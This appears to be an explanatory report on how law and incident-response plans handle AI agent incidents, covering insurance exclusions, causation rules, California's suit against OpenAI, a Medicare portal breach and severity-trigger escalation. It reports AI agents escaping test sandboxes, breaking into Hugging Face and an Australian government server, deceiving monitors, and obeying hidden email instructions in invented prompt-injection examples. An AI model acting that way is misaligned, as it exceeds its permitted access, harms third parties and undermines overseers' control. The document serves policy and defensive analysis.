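Another clause in the same policies covered interruptions when computers failed because of "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED". In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose their target, and no human directed a malicious act at the company. After a similar incident, an insurer could argue that the clause did not apply, and the victim would have to argue that software can act maliciously.

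### How insurers rewrote their exclusions

In August 2022, while the *Merck* appeal was pending, the insurance market Lloyd's of London issued new requirements for specialised cyber policies. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that, from 31 March 2023, new and renewed policies had to exclude losses from war, declared or not, and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Lloyd's worried that one such attack could lead to more claims at once than the market could bear.

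According to Carrier Management (2022), each policy also had to make clear whether it covered computers outside the affected state. Merck suffered most of its damage outside that state. The policy also needed a robust basis for the parties to agree on how to attribute an attack to a state.

The new exclusion depends on an attack's effects as well as its origin, so a state-backed theft from one company would not normally trigger it. But the insurer still has to show that a state was behind the attack, a question the New Jersey courts had avoided deciding. Lloyd's expected clearer wording to reduce disputes. Some observers expected more disputes because state backing is so hard to establish, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd’s Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022).

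DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some insurers at Lloyd's also complained that competitors elsewhere did not face the same restrictions. In 2024 Lloyd's updated its approach in the bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings*, which sorts clauses into types and treats those that do not meet the 2022 requirements as insufficiently clear or robust. The Lloyd's Market Association lists four types of clause with compliant cyber wording that insurers can use. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* observes that many versions are now in use, so two victims of the same attack could get different answers about whether they are covered.

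### When one cause is covered and another is not

When a loss has several causes, insurance law usually starts from the proximate cause, which generally means the most effective cause rather than the latest. In the British case *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918), a German submarine had torpedoed a ship. The crew got it to Le Havre, but a gale blew up and the port authorities, afraid that it would sink and block the quay, moved it to another berth. There it grounded at each low tide until it broke up and sank. The policy covered perils of the sea but excluded the consequences of hostilities. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause, so the insurer did not have to pay.

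California's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973) that an insurer had to pay because a covered cause had contributed to an injury independently of an excluded one. A man had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it fired at a light touch. While he was driving off-road on a hunting trip, he hit a bump and the gun went off, injuring a passenger. His home insurance covered careless handling of a gun but excluded the use of a car. In *Garvey v. State Farm* (1989), the same court limited the *Partridge* rule to liability insurance. For damage to the policyholder's own property, it asked which cause was predominant.

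Many insurers try to avoid these arguments with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it, regardless of what else contributed or in what order. These clauses became notorious after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when policies covered wind damage but excluded flooding. Courts in California and Washington will not enforce such a clause if the predominant cause is covered. Mississippi's Supreme Court ruled in *Corban v. USAA* (2009) that an insurer could not use the clause to avoid paying for damage the wind had done before the water arrived.

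A hypothetical claim shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company's insurance policy covers accidental data loss but excludes attacks by states. Hackers working for a state hide an instruction in an email, and the company's office agent follows it and deletes files, using a permission it didn't need to have. Restoring the files costs $2 million.

| Rule | What the court asks | What the insurer pays |
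|---|---|---|
| Predominant cause | Did the email or the permission matter more? | $2 million or nothing |
| Independent covered cause | Did the permission contribute independently? | $2 million if it did |
| Equal causes in English law | Did the excluded cause matter as much as the covered one? | Nothing if it did |
| Anti-concurrent causation clause | Did the email contribute at all? | Nothing, where courts enforce the clause |

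The email and the permission were both necessary under the removal test, so the test cannot identify a predominant cause. A court would have to judge their relative importance, and reasonable judges could disagree. The last rule is the easiest to apply, but it leaves a company uninsured for its own mistake whenever a state's hackers exploit that mistake.

Courts can also recognise causes that were not individually necessary. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered insurance that covered businesses for the effects of disease near their premises. The government would have closed businesses even without any one local case of COVID-19, but the court treated every case in the country before the closures as an equally effective cause of them. The same reasoning would suit the Hugging Face break-in, which hundreds of agents carried out.

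### When someone else's act contributes

A later person's intervention can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but this rule offers little protection if the intervention was the danger the wrongdoer should have guarded against. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, applies this limit even when the later act is a crime.

In the British case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers took a group of young offenders to an island to work and, according to the claim, went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven escaped at night, boarded one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the young men had chosen to escape. The officers were there to prevent such an escape.

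Under Article 13 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a producer remains fully liable when a defect in its product and a third party's act both cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The producer pays the victim in full and can then try to recover money from the attacker. A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault, for instance by not installing an update that would have prevented the damage.

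The 1985 directive already contained this rule about third parties. The main change for AI is that the new directive expressly counts software as a product. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

An agent's own choice would not count as a third party's act, because the agent is part of the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A consumer whose home assistant obeyed a malicious email and wiped the family's photographs might therefore have a claim, whether the court put more weight on the email or on the assistant's response. The consumer would still have to prove that the assistant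 was defective, although the directive allows courts to presume this in some technically complex cases.

Companies cannot use the directive to recover their own losses. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, and neither could an employee whose payroll file an agent had leaked but not destroyed or corrupted.

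### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July intrusion and the company's testing practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares.

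The two claims require different evidence about causes. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. If those promises were false, they were misleading regardless of why the agents broke out. The nuisance claim depends more on causation, because the state has to connect OpenAI's conduct to a danger to the public. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but need not have been the only cause.

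California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Xinhua also reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or misled customer, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

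The complaint alleges that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that these models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are compatible if the first is about the kind of harm and the second is about its details. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. The officers in *Dorset Yacht*, for example, did not need to know which boat the young men would take. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face to learn about a grader that did not exist, but it was much easier to foresee that some would leave the sandbox, particularly after the warnings in May and June.

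The complaint accuses OpenAI of developing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. It does not deny that the agents made choices, but it treats their conduct as a known hazard that the company should have contained. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", although nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference. This is a sound approach to deciding who is liable, because an agent cannot pay damages or obey a court order, and its misbehaviour does not excuse a company that had reason to expect it.

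In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point could hurt OpenAI in court, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. It may also help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though courts can find a whole industry careless.

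The state faces difficulties too. Public nuisance traditionally concerned land and property, and several state supreme courts have refused to extend it. Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024) describes a judge who let school districts pursue such claims where state law had not ruled them out, without deciding whether the companies were liable. OpenAI might also argue that an intrusion at one company did not interfere with a right the whole public shares, which may be why the complaint stresses the risk to anyone with an internet-connected computer.

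Some facts are also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report instead describes its own responders finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The court will be able to compare internal messages, logs and testimony before deciding which account is right.

### What responders can take from the law

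People handling an incident do not have that evidence, but they can borrow the distinction in *Morris* between intending to gain access and intending to cause damage. Recording these intentions separately would let a team write that an outsider deliberately hijacked an agent while leaving open who or what chose to delete the database. Teams can also follow the example of the trial judge in *Merck*, who did not decide who released NotPetya when the answer would not have changed the result. Hugging Face's clean-up likewise did not depend on knowing who was behind the intrusion.

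When evidence is missing, a court can still decide a case by ruling against the side with the burden of proof. An insurer that cannot prove an exclusion applies therefore loses, and the case ends. Incident responders have no such rule, and may have to shut systems down even if they cannot prove that an agent is still active in their network. Legal disputes can also take years. Morris's appeal ended more than two years after he released the worm, and Merck's last insurers settled six and a half years after NotPetya.

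Liability is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. The intruders who altered M.E.Doc were the most culpable people in the NotPetya case. Merck had no control over them, but it could limit how far a program could spread from its Ukrainian server, whether or not it was legally at fault for failing to do so earlier.

The legal consequences can still affect what a company should write in the first few days. Merck's insurers did not expressly raise the war exclusion until March 2018, almost nine months after the attack. A company that announces a "state-backed attack" on the first day may give its insurer a reason to refuse payment, perhaps because of a guess that later proves wrong. It is safer to record which accounts the intruder used, what the agent did and what data the company lost, and to mark any statement about who was responsible as provisional.

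## Response plans applied to incidents with several causes

Responders to a live intrusion may have only hours, so a response plan settles in advance who investigates, who repairs and who may shut systems down. The plan can assign these roles based on the incident's origin or on what responders can already see.

### The US directive divides the work by task

The main US federal rules are in the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive usually called PPD-41. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. The definition does not depend on intent, and it may cover a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

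Federal agencies responding to any cyber incident must carry out three tasks at the same time. Threat response means pursuing whoever is responsible by collecting evidence, attributing the incident, finding other victims and looking for ways to disrupt the intruder. Asset response means helping the victim protect its systems and warning others with the same weakness. Intelligence support means sharing what is known about the threat and analysing trends. Victims deal with their own customers, staff and legal duties.

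The directive also names lead agencies for significant incidents, which are those likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. The FBI leads the threat response, the Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Officials can therefore assign the work without first deciding whether the incident is an attack or an accident. However, the FBI's role is still based on an assumption about origin, which is that significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor".

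The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which also dates from 2016, puts the directive into practice. CISA does not appear to have finished replacing the plan. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, keeps the division by task. According to SecurityWeek, the draft also separates a detection phase, in which officials determine whether an incident is significant, from a response phase of containment and recovery.

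The table applies the directive's tasks to the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the intruders were OpenAI's own test agents.

| Task | What still works | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Collecting evidence, linking incidents, finding other victims | Nobody to arrest or deter |
| Asset response | Closing weaknesses, replacing credentials, warning others | Very little |
| Intelligence support | Sharing the agents' methods | The best evidence of motive is in OpenAI's records |
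| The victim's own response | Restoring services, informing customers | OpenAI was a victim as well as the agents' operator |

No task covers examining the model. Threat responders may act to "mitigate the immediate threat", which could include asking OpenAI to stop its test, but nobody is assigned to find out why the agents broke in, whether the same model is running elsewhere, or when it would be safe to restart it. Responders could not have answered those questions by helping Hugging Face. After Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, they remained active inside OpenAI's network for another six days.

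A fourth federal task could fill this gap. Responders would have the developer halt every run of the model, save its weights, instructions and logs, and replay the incident safely before any restart. Most of this work needs the developer's help, but someone else should also check the results. Under PPD-41, the group that coordinates the response to a significant incident can already include companies and non-governmental organisations, so the government could invite both OpenAI and an evaluator such as METR. The government could not use the group to force OpenAI to open its records, because the directive leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged.

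The directive also creates a problem when a company is both the victim and the source of an incident. Federal responders generally defer to an affected organisation on when to notify other affected companies and the public. This protects an ordinary victim's privacy, but it also lets an organisation whose own agents are breaking into other people's systems decide when those people find out. A breach in Australia showed that notification can take a long time.

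### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but the model had difficulty finding them.

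Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent found that the portal's public reporting page would pass instructions to the server without an account or password, and used this to run commands, read internal files and write a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

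Nobody had told the agent to break in, so autonomous misbehaviour was one origin. The flaw in the portal was an accident, as was OpenAI's failure to confine the agent to public information. The agent also tried to get non-public data from the health institute, but the institute's access controls stopped it, which comes close to a natural removal test.

The prime minister's office and Australia's national cyber and AI safety bodies learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the prime minister's office and the national bodies learned of it nine days later.

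Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI delayed notifying the government because it wanted to give a full account. The company later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could close the flaw and check for damage without knowing why the agent had entered its server. A message in mid-August with the date, the method and the affected portal would have been enough for the agency to start.

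The message OpenAI did send, at 2.42am on 10 September, concerned a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they began testing whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's head of cybersecurity told colleagues about a "potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

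The label accurately described the vulnerability in the portal but left out that an agent had already used it to get in, which the body of the email did mention. A vulnerability can often wait a few days for someone to verify it, whereas an intrusion calls for an immediate search for stolen data and other victims. Both would count as cyber incidents under PPD-41's definition, and the first US federal agency to hear of either would have to notify other relevant agencies rapidly. A similar rule in Australia might have saved much of the nine days, though none of the time before OpenAI's email.

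OpenAI's month of investigation did not produce a reliable account either. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, much of which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Responders have less reason to replace passwords and keys if they think nobody has seen them. An early warning may contain similar mistakes, but it leaves time to correct them.

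Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he ordered a forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI described "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help work out how governments and developers should respond to AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". Neither word quite describes what happened at the portal, because OpenAI did not intend the intrusion but the agent took deliberate steps to get in.

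### Rules that start before anyone knows the cause

In its August technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described a procedure for misaligned behaviour that it was adding to its safety response plan. The procedure will use severity triggers, which start a response based on observed effects, whatever their cause. Responders therefore do not need to know whether an outsider prompted the agent's behaviour. Examples of triggers include an agent trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation or circumventing another organisation's security controls.

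Monitoring software examines the agents' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests if nobody answers the page.

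The company plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate systems, coordinate notifying victims and approve a restart. It has published this list of decisions but not who will make them.

Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have paused its test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this depends on what counts as a false positive. If the term covers only alerts about behaviour that did not occur, the alert was genuine and the test should have stopped. If it also covers alerts about behaviour with an innocent explanation, a responder could again have dismissed the alert as normal test activity.

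The plan is weaker on notifying victims, because it provides for notification "where appropriate" and sets no deadline. When OpenAI published the plan on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. OpenAI did not email Services Australia for another 15 days.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Its eight criteria form a flowchart that ends in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Three kinds of event lead to escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone copies a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

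They published the criteria before the Medicare breach. The table applies them to it.

| Criterion | Applied to the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | Yes, according to OpenAI's records |
| Is this kind of incident excluded? | No |
| Does it require immediate escalation? | Yes, if the agent's conduct counts as loss of control |
| Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Probably, with the intrusion at Hugging Face and the access to other Australian sites |
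| How severe is the harm? | Apparently below the two highest of five levels |
| Does containment need other countries? | Yes, because the agent ran at a US company |
| Is there irreversible harm across borders? | None known |
| Did it narrowly avoid worse harm and reveal a wider weakness? | Arguably, since the agent could run commands on a government server |

The result is "escalate" if OpenAI had lost control of the agent, and otherwise probably "alert". Either would have been better than sending an email that went unread. The question about shared causes is particularly useful here because the failed attempt at the health institute helps to explain what the agent did next at Services Australia. OpenAI judged that the activity at the institute did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", which may be reasonable if that website is considered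 alone.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors and excluded the intent of whoever was behind an incident, partly because it is "rarely determinable at triage", the first quick assessment of an incident. Their first criterion still concerns a cause, because it discards incidents in which AI played no part. They tested the criteria on ten cases, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The flowchart discarded that case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

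Requiring AI involvement is reasonable for a developer, which can see what its own agents are doing, but much harder on a victim, who may see only strange commands on a server. The criteria allow for different levels of confidence, which helps if somebody suspects AI. Services Australia did not suspect anything until it read OpenAI's email. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are often the only ones who can see a danger early, and that they have the least incentive to report it.

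The flowchart discarded three of the ten cases, classed two as alerts and escalated five, including the 2025 espionage campaign. In one of the alert cases, a coding agent had publicly targeted a software maintainer who rejected its work. The criteria produced a decision even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. But the same people designed the criteria and judged the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results.

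### One incident under two rules

In this invented example, an electricity company uses an AI agent to answer billing questions. An outsider sends a question with a hidden instruction to forward one customer's bill to an outside address. The agent obeys, then starts sending other customers' bills too, at 1,000 an hour. It can do this because an employee gave it access to every account. Attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour all contributed, but at 09:00 the staff have only an alert that bills are going to an unknown address.

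Under an origin-first rule, the security team handles attacks, the IT department handles accidents and the agent's supplier handles misbehaviour. Only the team in charge may suspend the agent. Under a severity-first rule, the engineer on duty must pause any agent that sends customer data to an unapproved address, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

| Time | What the staff learn | Origin-first rule | Severity-first rule |
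|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Bills are going to an unknown address | The engineer looks for a break-in | The engineer saves the logs and checks the alert |
| 09:30 | There is no suspicious login | It looks like an accident, so IT takes over | The engineer pauses the agent after 500 bills have leaked |
| 11:00 | The agent has had access to every account for months without trouble | IT suspects misbehaviour and calls the supplier | IT restricts the agent's access |
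| 13:00 | An email contains a hidden instruction | It now looks like an attack, so security takes over | Security blocks the sender and searches for similar emails |
| 13:30 | The instruction asked for only one bill | Security suspends the agent after 4,500 bills have leaked | The supplier investigates why the agent sent the others |

Each decision under the origin-first rule is reasonable given the evidence at the time. The extra 4,000 bills leak because the authority to stop the agent moves from team to team along with the label. Staff learn the same facts at the same times under both rules, although in practice a pause might speed up or slow down the investigation.

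A sensible company with an origin-first plan would probably let the engineer stop the leak before anyone had classified it. It would then be combining two rules, which is better than using either alone. The most urgent decision would depend on a severity trigger, and later ones, such as whether to call the police, would depend on the incident's origin.

### The case for exclusive categories

Giving an incident a single label makit clear who is in charge. If three teams each handle one cause, they may wait for one another or give conflicting orders. For example, the IT department might restart a server just as the security team is about to copy its memory. PPD-41 reduces this problem by giving each task a lead agency, but nobody commands all the agencies. A company can go further and appoint one person to run the whole response, whatever caused the incident. That person needs the authority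 to settle disputes between teams, and labelling the incident doesn't give them that authority.

Some legal powers do require a finding about human conduct. Police generally need grounds to suspect a crime before they can get a search warrant, and a government cannot sanction an attacker it has not identified. Officials can make such a finding about one person's act without treating that act as the only cause of the incident, as US rules on transport accidents already allow. In the billing example, police could pursue the outsider for the hidden instruction while the supplier examined the agent.

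A clear accusation also helps deterrence. Attributing an intrusion to a hostile email, poor settings and unexpected model behaviour may suggest that nobody is to blame. The attacker could blame the agent, and the company could blame the attacker. But a record can list several causes and still include exactly what each person or company did wrong, much as the *Morris* ruling separated access from damage. Calling an event an attack when no human attacker took part, as at the Medicare portal, deters nobody and may draw attention away from the developer.

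The best argument for exclusive categories may be that they produce simple statistics. If each incident has one label, the totals add up to the number of incidents and trends are easy to follow. Gomez and colleagues note that banks could monitor operational losses for unusual changes only once they had agreed on categories and reported them consistently. This is a strong case for agreed definitions, which are also possible when an incident can have several labels.

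Suppose a regulator receives 100 incident reports in a year. Attacks contributed to 60 incidents, accidents to 50 and autonomous misbehaviour to 30. These counts add up to 140 because some incidents had more than one cause. The regulator can avoid confusion by counting combinations of causes. There are seven, from "attack only" to all three together, and each incident belongs to exactly one, so the totals add up to 100 without hiding any causes. With few incidents, some combinations will be too rare to show a trend, so the regulator should also publish the simpler totals for each cause.

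Labels can also be provisional. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have recorded an attack as suspected, a fault in its own software as confirmed and an agent's own misbehaviour as unknown. Five days later it could have ruled out the attack, confirmed the misbehaviour and dated each change. Even so, the first version might persist in headlines or reach an insurer. Staff may also tick every box to be safe, so a form should ask for at least one piece of evidence for each confirmed label.

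### What severity triggers cost

A severity trigger will sometimes stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. In the billing example, the unknown address might belong to a new auditor whom nobody had added to the approved list. Suppose each unnecessary pause costs the company $2,000 in staff time and each leaked bill costs $10 to put right. Pausing the agent at 09:30 instead of 13:30 saves $40,000, so the rule is worth having if it causes fewer than 20 unnecessary pauses for each leak of this size. A company with more than that should try to improve the alert before abandoning the rule.

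The calculation depends on people continuing to take the alerts seriously, which becomes less likely when most are false. A trigger that responds to any network scan would constantly interrupt hacking tests, while one that responds to contact with a system outside the test would produce fewer and more important alerts. An attacker who learned how the trigger works could also set it off deliberately to take a company's agents out of service.

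Some harms are always present, so a simple trigger for them would always be on. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm among a chatbot's millions of users, and warn that permanent escalation becomes meaningless. They suggest setting a tolerance and responding when the rate or severity of harm changes abnormally. The same approach could work for minor boundary violations by many agents, although a company would first need enough data to know the normal rate.

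If the threshold is too high, the trigger will miss warnings. The Medicare breach exposed no known patient records, so a rule triggered only by serious harm would have missed it. OpenAI's planned triggers avoid this by including attempts to cross a boundary. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review.

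A fast response can also destroy evidence. Shutting down an agent may erase its temporary files and unsaved reasoning, and rebuilding a server may remove traces of what the agent did there. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, it preserved the old server's storage before bringing a rebuilt one into service. PPD-41 requires federal agencies to balance investigative needs against a quick return to normal operations, but it has no specific instructions for AI agents.

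Responders can preserve more evidence by cutting the agent's network access and freezing its process before they shut anything down. They should also save the instructions, the tool records and the exact version of the model, which they would need to replay the incident later.
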